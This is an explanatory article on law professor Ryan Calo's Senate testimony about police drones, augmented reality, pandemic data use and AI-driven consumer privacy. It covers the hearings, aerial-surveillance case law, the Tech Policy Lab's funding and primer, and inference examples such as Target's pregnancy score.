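# Ryan Calo's Senate testimony on robotics, augmented reality, AI and privacy

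## The three Senate hearings and the Tech Policy Lab

Ryan Calo is an American law professor at the University of Washington in Seattle who writes about privacy, robotics and artificial intelligence. He has testified in person before Senate committees three times: on police drones in March 2013, on augmented reality (AR, technology that senses the user's surroundings and overlays information on them in real time) in November 2016, and on AI and consumer privacy in July 2024. He also testified in writing in April 2020, when the Commerce Committee collected seven statements on using data against the coronavirus without holding an in-person hearing. The July 2024 hearing appears to be his latest as of December 2026.

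Calo also co-founded the university's Tech Policy Lab, a research unit that combines law, information science and computer science. He spoke for the Lab at some appearances and only for himself, as a legal scholar, at others. This affects how much weight the testimony can bear, since only some of it had the backing of a team from all three disciplines.

### From private practice to robotics

According to Wikipedia's *Ryan Calo*, he studied philosophy at Dartmouth College and then investigated allegations of police misconduct; he was also educated at the University of Michigan. He later practiced privacy law as an associate in the Washington, D.C., office of Covington & Burling, according to his 2024 prepared statement in the University of Washington School of Law's *Professor Ryan Calo Speaks Before U.S. Senate*. In March 2013, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced him at the Senate Judiciary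 Committee's drone hearing as an assistant professor who co-chaired the American Bar Association's committee on robotics and AI and was still affiliated with Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, where he had been a director. The introduction appears in the hearing's printed record, *The Future of Drones in America* (2013).

Calo explained his turn to robotics in a blog essay that same month. The blogger Dissent (2013) quoted its opening in *Calo*, a short post on a privacy news site. Calo began thinking seriously about robots and the law when he left private practice, and in 2011 he concluded that drones could bring about "a new Warren and Brandeis moment". Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis were Boston lawyers whose 1890 article "The Right to Privacy", written partly in reaction to portable cameras and an intrusive press, shaped much of later American privacy law. Calo thought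 that people's gut reaction to robots, their fascination with flight and their association of drones with war might together force a similar rethinking. So drones interested him largely as a way to change privacy law in general. He testified about them nine days after the post.

### The Tech Policy Lab

The university launched the Lab on September 12, 2013. Its release, Tech Policy Lab (2013), named three founding directors: Calo from law, Batya Friedman from the Information School and Tadayoshi Kohno from computer science. Friedman said technology was advancing quickly and policymakers were trying to catch up. Kohno complained that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists seldom worked on such problems in the same lab. The founders planned publications, training sessions and tools for policymakers, and wanted engineers to understand how design decisions can conflict with existing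 law.

Microsoft supplied the Tech Policy Lab's founding gift of $1.7 million, and Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, attended the launch. The university pledged to accept corporate money only as unrestricted gifts, with no contracts or promised results. *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025), the Lab's retrospective, repeats the rule for private donors and adds that government and foundation grants follow protocols meant to protect the Lab's autonomy. These terms stop donors from ordering findings, but they cannot remove a donor's interest in the subjects the Lab studies or the Lab's interest in future gifts.

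The Lab has stayed small by design, with a few faculty associates from fields such as linguistics, electrical engineering and urban planning. Aylin Caliskan of the Information School joined as a co-director in January 2024, and Friedman is now co-director emeritus.

The Tech Policy Lab's research is hard to separate from Calo's own. The Lab's retrospective counts papers he wrote alone as Lab publications, including "The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission" (2014) and "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" (2015). It also lists press coverage of his research on digital market manipulation, his term for firms using data about consumers, and control over design, to exploit each person's weaknesses. Authorship is a better test than the Lab's label, because a paper that lawyers and computer scientists wrote together has had some checking across disciplines that a solo law review article has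 not.

### How Senate testimony works

A committee invites its witnesses. Leahy, for example, said that he and the senior Republican, Chuck Grassley, had chosen the 2013 panel to cover a variety of perspectives. Each witness files a prepared statement, which goes into the record in full, and then gives a shorter spoken version. At the AR hearing, the chairman asked for about five minutes each (Senate Commerce Committee, *Exploring Augmented Reality*, 2017). Senators then take turns asking questions, and can later send more in writing, known as questions for the record. The answers go into the printed volume with the transcript. The government printed the volume for the November 2016 hearing in 2017 and the one for the July 2024 hearing in 2025.

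A witness's prepared text, spoken summary, live answers and written answers can differ a good deal, and not every witness leaves all four. In 2013 Calo declined to read his statement aloud, told the senators he was mostly there to answer questions, and made only a few points. He later sent written answers to Grassley and Mike Lee. In 2016 the written questions came from Marco Rubio and Joe Manchin, and in 2024 from Maria Cantwell, Ben Ray Luján and Ted Cruz.

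Senators can challenge a witness's weak claims, but each has only a few minutes and often uses them to discuss a bill they want to pass or stop. The hearings therefore do not amount to peer review.

### Police drones, March 20, 2013

Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee. Public debate about drones was then mostly about killing terrorism suspects abroad, and he wanted a hearing on the domestic, non-military use of drones. He cited a Federal Aviation Administration estimate that as many as 30,000 drones could be flying in national airspace by the end of the decade. He had a two-pound police helicopter held up for the room as an example.

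The helicopter belonged to the Mesa County Sheriff's Office in Colorado, whose drone program manager, Benjamin Miller, was the first witness. His office had flown 185 hours in just over 40 missions across four years, mainly for search and rescue and crime scene reconstruction. Amie Stepanovich of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked Congress to require warrants for police use, with narrow exceptions. Michael Toscano, who led the industry's trade association, forecast 70,000 new jobs and objected to the word "drone". Leahy told him the senators would decide what to call the machines. Calo, the panel's scholar, spoke last. He thought the public's fears were well founded but was wary of a national law aimed only at drones.

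The Tech Policy Lab launched almost six months after Calo's 2013 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which listed him only as an assistant professor of law. His testimony was based on his own scholarship.

### Augmented reality, November 16, 2016

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee when it took up augmented reality. In *Commerce to Convene First Congressional Hearing on Augmented Reality* (2016), the committee billed the session as Congress's first on the subject. Pokémon GO, a game in which players hunt digital creatures through a phone camera, prompted the hearing. The game had filled parks and sidewalks that summer, and Thune opened by describing the crowds. Earlier in the day, senators had tried the game, an industrial smart helmet and a heads-up display for cars.

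Calo was the only academic among the witnesses, and he raised most of the potential problems. John Hanke ran Niantic, which made Pokémon GO, and Brian Mullins ran DAQRI, which made the helmet. Stanley Pierre-Louis was general counsel of the Entertainment Software Association, the video game industry's trade body, and Brian Blau analyzed the market for the research firm Gartner. Thune warned against regulating too early, and Blau asked for innovation "without undue restrictions".

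At this hearing, Calo spoke for the Tech Policy Lab. The committee listed him as its faculty co-director, and his statement, which the Lab posted as *Director Calo Testifies on Augmented Reality Before U.S. Senate* (2016), is in the first person plural ("We have studied AR"). The statement is five short paragraphs, mostly questions for industry. The findings are in the 2015 white paper he appended, which has nine authors. In its retrospective, the Lab credits that paper with prompting the invitation.

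Microsoft's gift matters most here. Blau named Microsoft first among the companies competing to sell AR headsets, so the Lab's founding donor had a direct commercial stake in the subject. Calo did not mention the gift in the five paragraphs. Nothing in them favors Microsoft, and his questions about constant recording were awkward for any headset maker, but disclosing the gift would have been useful to the senators.

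### "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" and the White House workshop

Two weeks later, on November 30, 2016, a subcommittee of the same committee met in the same room for a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". It is easy to confuse with Calo's, but he was not a witness. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness, convened it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) gave five names:

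- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research
- Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University
- Andrew Futreal of the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center
- Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI
- Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Futreal may not have appeared. The Computing Research Association, a body for computer science departments and laboratories, listed only the other four in an account published that day, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*.

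The Lab has only a thin connection to this hearing. On May 24, 2016, it and the university's law school co-hosted the first in a series of White House public workshops on AI (Tech Policy Lab, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Calo spoke there and, according to MIT Technology Review (2016), was one of the organizers. The workshop addressed who is legally responsible when an automated system turns down a loan or crashes a car. Ed Felten, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, told the audience that the government was nowhere near regulating AI broadly.

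Felten then co-chaired the federal subcommittee that drafted the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016. According to its cover letter, the report followed public outreach that included five workshops co-hosted with universities and others (the university had announced four) and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. The Lab had helped to host one of these consultations. Cruz's subcommittee cited the report as background in its hearing notice. It is unclear how far the senators discussed the report, because the CRA account of the session does not mention it.

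### The paper hearing, April 9, 2020

With the Capitol disrupted by the pandemic, the Commerce Committee under Mississippi Republican Roger Wicker held "Enlisting Big Data in the Fight Against Coronavirus" entirely in writing. Statements went online at 10 a.m., and senators' questions were due by the end of the day. Witnesses then had 96 business hours to reply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Provides Senate Testimony on Strategies to Mitigate Privacy Risks* (2020). The Hunton Privacy Blog's *Senate Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on Data and the Coronavirus* (2020) lists the other six witnesses: Graham Dufault of ACT | The App Association, Leigh Freund of the Network Advertising Initiative, Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, Dave Grimaldi of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Inder Singh, founder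 of the thermometer company Kinsa.

In *Enlisting Big Data in the Fight Against Coronavirus*, Calo (2020) distinguished data about communities from data about individuals. He largely supported using the first kind, such as Google's reports on how much people in an area were traveling compared with a normal month, because they showed only percentages. He doubted that contact-tracing apps, which warn users who may have crossed paths with an infected person, would do enough good to justify the intrusion. If joining is voluntary, a neighborhood where few people install the app looks safe because few people there are reporting. Self-reporting also misses carriers without symptoms, up to a quarter of those infected according to the official estimate he cited. Anonymous reports invite abuse, such as from a shopkeeper who wants a rival closed. He considered South Korea and Singapore poor precedents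 because officials there had compelled people to comply.

Calo acknowledged reports that connected thermometers from Kinsa, fellow witness Singh's company, had detected the effect of social distancing within a day. But he cautioned that if officials used such data to decide where to send supplies, they would favor places where enough people could afford a thermometer costing $35.99 to $69.99. Singh stressed that Kinsa aggregated its data and that users opted in to sharing their location, which addresses privacy but not Calo's concern about who can afford a thermometer. Calo closed by asking that any emergency use of data end with the emergency.

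The Tech Policy Lab says that this testimony, like Calo's at the AR hearing, drew on recommendations in Lab materials. Calo wrote in a footnote that the opinions were his own and that he gave his affiliations only for identification. His account seems more accurate, because none of his fourteen numbered notes cites a Lab publication, although he did thank María Angel, a doctoral candidate whom the Lab lists among its alumni, for research help.

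### AI and consumer privacy, July 11, 2024

By 2024 Cantwell, a Democrat from Calo's own state, chaired the Commerce Committee and wanted to pass the American Privacy Rights Act, a national privacy bill she had drafted with Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers. The hearing's title, "The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant", already stated her conclusion that privacy needed protection. The Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of the same title (2025) shows that she cited Calo's testimony in her opening remarks, before he spoke. Cruz, now the senior Republican, also wanted a national standard but rejected this bill.

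Calo's fellow witnesses were Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York; Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; and Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, the trade group that had sent Dufault in 2020. Calo argued that AI makes existing privacy problems worse and that Congress should pass a comprehensive law. He told the senators that he had co-founded the Lab and a second university center, the Center for an Informed Public, which studies misinformation, but said his views were "entirely my own". His prepared statement supports this. He cited law review articles by himself and other privacy scholars for its central claim about how companies design what consumers see.

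Calo's prepared statement also contains disclosures that he left out of his opening remarks. In the text that the University of Washington School of Law posted, he says that he sits on the board of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, and serves as a "privacy judge" for the World Bank. The World Bank role is probably a seat on the three-member panel that reviews complaints under the bank's privacy policy; the Lab says one of its co-directors chairs that panel. He also occasionally advises companies on technology policy and ethics, and is of counsel (a lawyer affiliated with a firm without being a partner or an associate) to Wade, Kilpela & Slade. A federal privacy law could affect the companies he advises and the firm's work, but he named no clients and did not describe the firm's cases, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether those interests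 might give him reason to support or oppose such a law.

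## Privacy in public places: drones and augmented reality

Calo argued in his 2013 testimony that drones make it cheap to watch people from the air and that American law does little to stop anyone from doing it. Most of the relevant law comes from the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. Police usually need a warrant to search a home, but they don't need one for an observation that does not count as a search. To decide whether an observation is a search, courts ask whether officers physically intruded on someone's property or violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, which is one that the person actually held and that society accepts as reasonable.

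### The essay behind the testimony

Calo (2011) had made most of this argument 15 months earlier in *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst*, with a more hopeful ending. He thought drones could give privacy law the "visceral jolt" it needed and so strengthen it, bringing about a new Warren and Brandeis moment. Modern privacy violations are hard to picture, he wrote, because they tend to happen when a distant server matches two records or one advertiser merges with another. He thought the lack of a vivid example helped explain why the law had stalled. A drone over a neighborhood is easy to picture, and people under it would feel watched whether or not anyone used the footage.

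That same month, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that a Predator B drone had helped catch a suspect in North Dakota. Calo (2011) mentioned the story in *To Catch With A Predator* and referred readers to his essay.

Calo also described how the jolt might not come. Officials could bring in drones for large events needing extra security and then leave them in place, or use only drones that nobody on the ground would notice. He thought this would take a deliberate, coordinated effort, and instead expected drones to fill the sky quickly once aviation rules were relaxed.

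### Cheaper flights, and more of them

The hearing provided good evidence that drones are cheaper to fly than manned aircraft. Benjamin Miller of the Mesa County Sheriff's Office put the direct cost of flying his drones at $25 an hour, compared with $250 to thousands of dollars for manned aircraft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record. His team had surveyed the county landfill for $200, a job that cost nearly $10,000 a year by plane. Calo inferred that cheaper surveillance would mean more of it. Miller was less worried. He said he could not recall a persistent surveillance operation in 13 years and that drones capable of one were not affordable.

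Calo was right about the volume of drone flights. Las Vegas police flew more than 10,000 drone missions in 2025, Kim reports in *Modern Drone Surveillance*, whereas Mesa County had flown about 40 in four years. Some departments now keep drones in docking stations and launch them on 911 calls before any officer arrives. When a battery runs low, a replacement drone can take off within seconds. In May 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a faster process for granting waivers to such programs, and it approved more than 410 in the first two months.

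Mission counts do not show how much of this is the kind of surveillance Calo feared, since many flights respond to specific emergency calls. Drone use in Sonoma County, California, is closer to what he feared. The county's code enforcement division has flown more than 700 drone flights since 2019 and taken over 5,600 images of private property, according to an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit that Kim cites. Some of the drones flew as low as 100 feet.

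### What police may see from above

For the claim that people have almost no privacy from the air, Calo relied on three Supreme Court decisions:

- In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Court held that police did not conduct a search when they looked into a backyard from a plane at 1,000 feet.
- In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), it held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed no warrant to have a commercial photographer take pictures of a chemical plant from the air.
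- In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it accepted evidence that an officer saw from a helicopter at 400 feet, through gaps in a greenhouse roof.

Calo wrote in his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee that he saw "no reason why these precedents would not extend readily to drones". He was describing the law and did not approve of it. When Leahy asked whether the cases gave enough guidance on drones, Calo said he was not sure they were adequate even for manned aircraft.

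Senator Grassley asked how low a drone could fly, and whether hovering would matter. Calo thought that a drone very close to a house might be trespassing but that one a few hundred feet up probably would not be. He doubted that hovering made a constitutional difference, because the helicopter in *Riley* could hover too. The New Mexico Supreme Court took a different view in 2015, holding that "prolonged hovering" low enough to interfere with a man's property was unconstitutional, according to EPIC's *New Mexico Supreme Court Finds Warrantless Aerial Surveillance Violates Fourth Amendment* (2015). That reasoning may not help someone under a small, quiet drone that disturbs nothing on the ground.

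Several state courts have moved further from the 1980s cases. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that police need a warrant to use a powerful zoom lens to photograph the area around a home from an aircraft, according to DroneDJ's *Alaska bars use of police aircraft, zoom lens photos without warrant* (2024). One justice would have required a warrant for any targeted aerial surveillance of a home, with or without a zoom lens, the Juneau Empire reported. The state's public safety department said its drone program already complied with the ruling. In July 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals faulted state police for using an aerial camera without a warrant in a marijuana case, according to West Linn Tidings' *Oregon police erred in use of aerial surveillance camera for marijuana bust* (2025).

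These rulings do not bind other states. The digital rights group EFF notes that the courts in Alaska, Hawaii and Vermont relied on their own state constitutions. It also says at least half a dozen states have laws requiring police to get a warrant to use drones, with exceptions.

Other courts have avoided the question. A Michigan appeals court held that a township conducted a search when its drone photographed a family's land without a warrant. In May 2024, however, the state's Supreme Court let the township use the pictures in a zoning case even if taking them had been unconstitutional, according to the Institute for Justice (2024), which represented the family. In California, Keni Mae Meyer sued Sonoma County over drone flights above her home. A federal judge dismissed her complaint in July 2025 because it lacked detail about the flights, though the county held most of that information.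 The judge gave her three weeks to refile. As of early 2026, Kim reports, the US Supreme Court had not decided whether low, persistent drone surveillance is a search. Calo's reading of federal law therefore still largely holds for a single short flight.

### Following, sniffing and sensing heat

Calo's diagnosis is most dated on long-term tracking. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they attach a GPS device to a car to track it. Calo doubted that this ruling would cover a drone, which can follow a car without touching it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the Court held that police also conduct a search when they obtain prolonged records of a phone's location, even though they attach no device. The judges were concerned with how much a long record reveals about someone's life.

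Lower courts have since applied similar reasoning to cameras. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled against Baltimore's police, whose contractor had photographed most of the city from planes and stored the images so that officers could retrace people's movements. The same year, Colorado's Supreme Court held that continuously filming a fenced yard from a pole for three months was a search. Calo had written in a footnote to his 2011 essay that the law could change if the Supreme Court accepted the "mosaic theory", the idea that many individually harmless observations can add up to a search. It remains hard to say whether using a drone to follow one car for one afternoon is a search.

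Calo's most unusual worry was that police could fly drones that test the air for drug particles, on the same logic that lets them use drug dogs. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Place* (1983) that a drug dog's sniff of luggage is not a search, and in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) it extended this to a car at a traffic stop. It reasoned that the dog reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to keep private. Amie Stepanovich of EPIC added that such sensors might flag people who had touched a trace of something by accident.

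Six days after the hearing, the Court held in *Florida v. Jardines* that officers conducted a search by bringing a drug dog onto a homeowner's porch. But the majority relied on the officers' physical intrusion, and a drone sampling the air above the street does not intrude in that way. The ruling therefore narrowed the gap Calo identified but did not close it.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police conducted a search when they used a thermal imager, a device not in general public use, to learn what was happening inside a home. Calo argued that this protection would weaken once the FAA let businesses fly drones, which he expected in 2015, because the public could then buy the technology too. His argument conflated the aircraft with the sensor. Cheap drones do not by themselves put thermal cameras in general public use, though cheaper thermal cameras might. In the Alaska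 case, police lost even though anyone can buy a zoom lens, so courts need not treat public availability as decisive.

### Private users and the predicted backlash

The Fourth Amendment restrains only government, so the main remedy Calo discussed against a neighbor or newspaper was a lawsuit for intrusion upon seclusion, a tort (civil wrong) that covers outrageous invasions of privacy. Courts usually follow the Fourth Amendment's approach in these suits and find little privacy in public. He acknowledged an exception from 1964, when an Alabama court sided with a woman after a newspaper photographed her in public as the wind lifted her dress. But he told Senator Klobuchar that someone who flew a $300 drone around the neighborhood would probably not face a suit. He told Grassley that police could also obtain a company's drone video without a warrant, unless they had asked the company to record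 it.

Calo called drones "flying smartphones", useful to firefighters, businesses and hobbyists, and feared that Americans would reject them if nobody dealt with the privacy problem. He said people had begun shopping online only once security was good enough, and drones would need similar trust. He therefore proposed, as a stopgap, that the FAA ask applicants for privacy plans. Michael Toscano, the industry's witness, answered that drones carry the same cameras and sensors as manned aircraft, so any new rules should concern what government does with the information.

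The growth in police drone flights counts against the prediction that the public would reject drones. Public resistance has had an effect in some places, but it has not stopped adoption. A 2025 Oregon bill to give police more freedom to use drones died in committee without a vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon police erred in use of aerial surveillance camera for marijuana bust* (2025). EFF lists Nevada among the states that require warrants, and Las Vegas has one of the busiest programs that Kim describes. That might mean that safeguards make people more willing to accept drones, as Calo argued, or only that the exceptions to the warrant requirement are broad.

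The hope he expressed in his essay, that drones would spur changes in privacy law, has fared no better. Drones have prompted state statutes and some state rulings, but *Carpenter*, the biggest federal change, came from a case about phone records. Calo had thought that invisible data of this kind would not change the law because people would find it too hard to picture.

### The Lab's primer on augmented reality

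By the 2016 hearing, the issue was cameras that people might wear all day. Calo's evidence was a paper appended to his statement, the Tech Policy Lab's *Augmented Reality: A Technology and Policy Primer* (2015). The University of Washington Information School (2016) described the paper as the Lab's first official white paper for a policy audience.

Computer scientists on the team defined the technology, information scientists considered how it would affect different groups, and legal researchers looked for assumptions in existing law that AR might upset. The team also refined its analysis with "diversity panels" of people whose experience or expertise lay outside the tech mainstream. The paper gives special attention to disabled users, who may rely on AR to replace a sense and could be in danger if it suddenly fails. It also considers young people in custody, who might gain hands-on training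 from AR but suffer if it showed their records to neighbors and landlords. The paper does not describe the panels' size, membership or effect on the analysis, so it is hard to judge how much they contributed.

The primer contains no new experiments. Its bibliography includes a 2014 conference paper on AR law by five of the nine authors, and several technical studies by Lab members and others. In one study, Tamara Denning, Tadayoshi Kohno and a colleague asked bystanders how they felt about AR glasses recording near them. In another, Franziska Roesner, Kohno and colleagues worked on using cues in the surroundings to control what continuously recording devices may capture.

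The authors define AR by six features, most of which appear in most systems. Glasses that help someone who forgets faces would have all six:

- They sense the surroundings through a camera.
- They process the images in real time.
- They overlay a name on the wearer's view.
- The name is relevant to what the wearer is doing at that moment.
- They recognize a face and track it as the person moves.
- They are wearable.

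### Collection and display

The authors sort the legal problems into collection, meaning what a device records, and display, meaning what it shows the user.

Suppose someone wears recording glasses at home while a friend visits, and the glasses send video to the manufacturer's servers. The company can see inside the house, and so can anyone who hacks it. Police may also get the video more easily, because under the third-party doctrine people have a weaker expectation of privacy in information they willingly give a company. The friend has not agreed to any of this. As such glasses become more common, courts might also decide that nobody can reasonably expect to go unrecorded, which would weaken everyone's privacy protection.

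According to the paper, the strain might instead lead courts to reconsider these doctrines. The Court moved in that direction in *Carpenter* when it refused to leave location records unprotected just because a phone company held them. The design of the glasses matters too, because if they process video themselves and then delete it, there is no video on a server to steal or demand. John Hanke of Niantic told senators that Pokémon GO worked roughly like this and sent no camera images to his company.

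An augmented reality display can cause problems even if the device stores nothing. Imagine an interviewer whose glasses automatically show each applicant's arrest record, in a place where employers are not allowed to consider arrests when hiring. The interviewer may try to ignore the record, but a rejected applicant can argue that it influenced the decision. The primer notes that decision makers are often better off not knowing such things. A display can also cause physical harm, for example if a windshield system puts an advertisement over a stop sign. The Tech Policy Lab had applied the primer to Pokémon GO that summer, and its *PokemonGO and Policy for Augmented Reality Applications* (2016) noted Calo's point that a game that sends players to real places might create a legal nuisance.

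The primer ends with five recommendations:

- Build systems that can adapt, and write laws that do not assume AR will keep its present form.
- Conduct threat modeling, which means working out who might attack a system and how.
- Coordinate with designers, so that engineers understand policymakers' values and policymakers understand the technology.
- Consult people with different experiences and abilities.
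- Acknowledge tradeoffs, such as the privacy cost of faster processing in the cloud.

These recommendations are called "conditional" because policymakers can use them whatever values they want to advance. That makes them easy to accept but gives legislators little guidance. For example, they don't propose a rule for a senator who thinks glasses should never identify strangers.

### The senators' questions in 2016

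Safety got more attention than privacy. In his written opening statement, Senator Bill Nelson asked how to protect bystanders who did not know they were being recorded, but he used his one spoken question to ask whether a hacker could make a pilot see a flock of birds that was not there. Brian Mullins of DAQRI said yes. According to the Senate Commerce Committee record, Calo answered that hiding a stop sign would be simpler, and that companies had to take threat modeling seriously "when bones instead of bits are on the line". He also described how Kohno had thrown down his phone and broken it after an exterminator's advertisement made a spider seem to appear on it, which Calo compared to a digital assault. The story illustrates the risk well, but it involved an ordinary phone advertisement and does not show how often AR would cause such harm.

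Senator Gary Peters asked about cyberattacks. Calo wanted Congress to make clear that researchers may look for flaws in AR products without risking a lawsuit under anti-hacking or copyright law. Hanke, whose company faced constant attacks, complained that there often seemed to be no law enforcement to help. In his written answers, Hanke asked Congress to review the same two laws, apparently to make them more useful against attackers. No senator asked Calo about his point on discrimination in job interviews.

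The industry witnesses thought it was too early for new rules. Brian Blau of Gartner wrote to Senator Rubio that Congress should monitor privacy and security but could not yet know whether it needed new laws. Stanley Pierre-Louis of the Entertainment Software Association argued that existing law was flexible enough and cited the Federal Trade Commission's success in applying old advertising rules to websites. Senator Cory Booker, who had read the Lab's paper, also warned against regulating out of fear of the worst case.

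Calo agreed with them about timing, telling Rubio that regulating AR "at this early stage would be unwise". But he also called privacy and consumer protection laws "critical" because they reassure people that new products are safe to try, much as he had argued about drones. He mentioned legal immunity for platforms as another way for government to help. Most of his other written answers were about AR's benefits. He told Rubio about research on helping autistic children recognize emotions, and told Senator Manchin that one headset could replace several costly training facilities in rural areas.

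### Camera glasses and face recognition

The collection problem arose in consumer products before the display problem. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from Meta's camera glasses to software that searched for strangers' faces online and then looked up their names and home addresses. The results appeared on a phone because the glasses had no screen. In September 2025 Meta began selling glasses with a small display in one lens, which is the hardware needed for the Lab's job-interview example.

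This partly supports Calo's caution in 2016, because rules written for the headsets of that year might have missed ordinary-looking glasses that record but display nothing. The case for waiting was weaker for face recognition, because the Lab had already used it as an example in 2015 and a rule about identifying strangers would not have depended on what the glasses looked like.

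## How AI changes consumer privacy: data demand, inference and manipulation

In 2013 and 2016 Calo testified about machines that watch people. By July 2024 he was more worried about what companies do with the records they already hold. As Calo (2024) argued in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, AI makes consumer privacy worse in three ways, each with its own remedy:

- AI makes companies want more personal data. Congress should require data minimization, which means collecting and keeping no more than a permitted purpose needs.
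- AI can "derive the intimate from the available", for example by working out from someone's shopping that she is pregnant. The law should treat a sensitive inference (a private fact deduced from data that do not state it) like sensitive data that a company collected directly.
- AI widens the gap in knowledge and power between companies and consumers. Congress should pass rules against misusing data.

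The third remedy is the vaguest, because Calo did not say what would count as misuse.

### An older definition of AI

Calo defines AI as a collection of methods for "approximating some aspect of human or animal cognition using machines". He took the wording from his essay *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (Calo, 2017). He had also used it, with "probably" added, in answers to a California state commission as co-director of the Tech Policy Lab (*Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo*, Calo, 2018). The definition is broad enough to cover both a retailer's statistical model from 2010 and ChatGPT, and most of the evidence in his 2024 testimony concerned older systems.

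In the essay, Calo described himself as a law professor "with no formal training in AI" and called his views idiosyncratic. He disclosed that his lab received money from Microsoft and two foundations. He had already made the second and third claims in the essay, but more tentatively. He wrote that institutions with enough data would "one day" make guesses people could not imagine, but in 2024 he said companies "really can" tell who is pregnant.

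Calo's position on data collection changed more. In 2017 he worried about "data parity" because a handful of companies held so much data that smaller firms and universities could not keep up, and those companies could cite privacy as a reason not to share it. In 2024 he did not raise this concern and asked for less data collection. The two goals can conflict, since limiting new collection may do little about the data large companies already have.

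### The demand for data

Developers train AI on huge amounts of data by and about people. Calo first argues that this gives them an incentive to scrape the web, collect whatever their own customers produce and store the data indefinitely in case it proves useful.

Calo's opening examples are serious privacy failures, but none of them came from a company's need to train AI. They support his more modest point that privacy was already in a bad state. OfficeMax sent a man a letter addressed to "Mike Seay, Daughter Killed in a Car Crash". Cambridge Analytica obtained details of 87 million people through a Facebook app. General Motors sold data on customers' driving habits to insurers without the customers' consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against General Motors in January 2025, with a proposed order barring it from giving drivers' data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

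Data minimization would have applied directly to General Motors. It would do less about scraping, because many state privacy laws exempt publicly available information, and a federal law with the same exemption would leave much AI training unaffected. Maryland's strict version, in effect since October 2025, generally limits companies to collecting what is reasonably necessary for a product or service the customer asked for.

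Morgan Reed, the app industry's witness, objected to rules of this kind. In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he argued that AI is useful because it finds things people were not looking for, so the purpose of a dataset often changes after a company collects it. He opposed banning all processing except for listed purposes, and preferred to prohibit particular harmful uses, judged by the context and by what consumers would reasonably expect. That would give developers more freedom but also let companies keep data for purposes they have not thought of yet, which Calo wants to stop.

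Calo also applied this claim too broadly. When Senator Cantwell asked in writing how a privacy law could prevent deepfake scams, he answered that deepfakes need enormous amounts of training data and that such a law could keep this data from being repurposed. But a privacy law would do little to stop a scammer from imitating a celebrity with an existing tool and public recordings.

To show that the public shares his concern, Calo cited a Pew Research Center survey. He wrote that 81 percent of Americans assume AI companies will use their information in ways that make them uncomfortable. At the hearing he made a broader claim, that they assume companies will use AI in such ways. Pew surveyed 5,101 US adults in May 2023, and 81 percent of those who had heard of AI, not of all Americans, expected companies' use of it to lead to uses of people's personal information that people would not be comfortable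 with. Calo's written version is closer to this finding. He did not mention that 62 percent of the same group thought companies would also use the information to make life easier.

### Why listed categories fail

Many privacy laws give extra protection to listed kinds of data, such as health records. Suppose a law requires a store to get consent before collecting health information. A customer buys unscented lotion, zinc supplements and a large bag. These purchases don't count as health information, so the store doesn't need her consent to record them. Its software compares them with the purchases of women who have told the store their due dates, and estimates that she is very likely pregnant. The store has now inferred the kind of information the law was meant to protect, without her disclosing it.

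She could not have prevented this by being careful about her own health data, because the software learned the pattern from other customers. Calo quoted the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman, who calls this an "inference economy," in which organizations use the data they have to generate information about the people who supplied it and about others.

Calo proposes adding inferences to the list of sensitive information. He told Senator Klobuchar that this would be the most effective tool, and that data minimization would help by reducing the data companies can draw inferences from. Washington State's 2023 health data law, which Calo cited as one of the state laws Congress could look to, already covers health information that a company infers from other data. The state attorney general's guidance gives a retailer's pregnancy score as an example. The European Union's top court took a similar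 approach in 2022, when it ruled that information can count as sensitive if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, as a spouse's name might.

This works best when a company records its conclusion. An advertising system can learn to show cribs to certain shoppers without anyone storing the word "pregnant", and a regulator would then have to argue about what the system had in effect inferred. Lawmakers would also have to decide how confident a guess must be before the law applies, and whether wrong guesses count. They probably should, since a woman can lose her job because her employer wrongly believes she is pregnant.

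### Target and the pregnancy score

Calo's best-known example comes from The New York Times' *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), a magazine article by Charles Duhigg. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the retailer Target, studied how the shopping of women on its baby registry changed as their due dates approached. He found about 25 products he could use together to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date. He then applied this scoring to every regular female shopper in Target's national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

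The article does not report how often the model was right. The 87 percent probability it gives is for a shopper whom a Target employee made up as an illustration. Target said that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccurate information but refused to say which ones.

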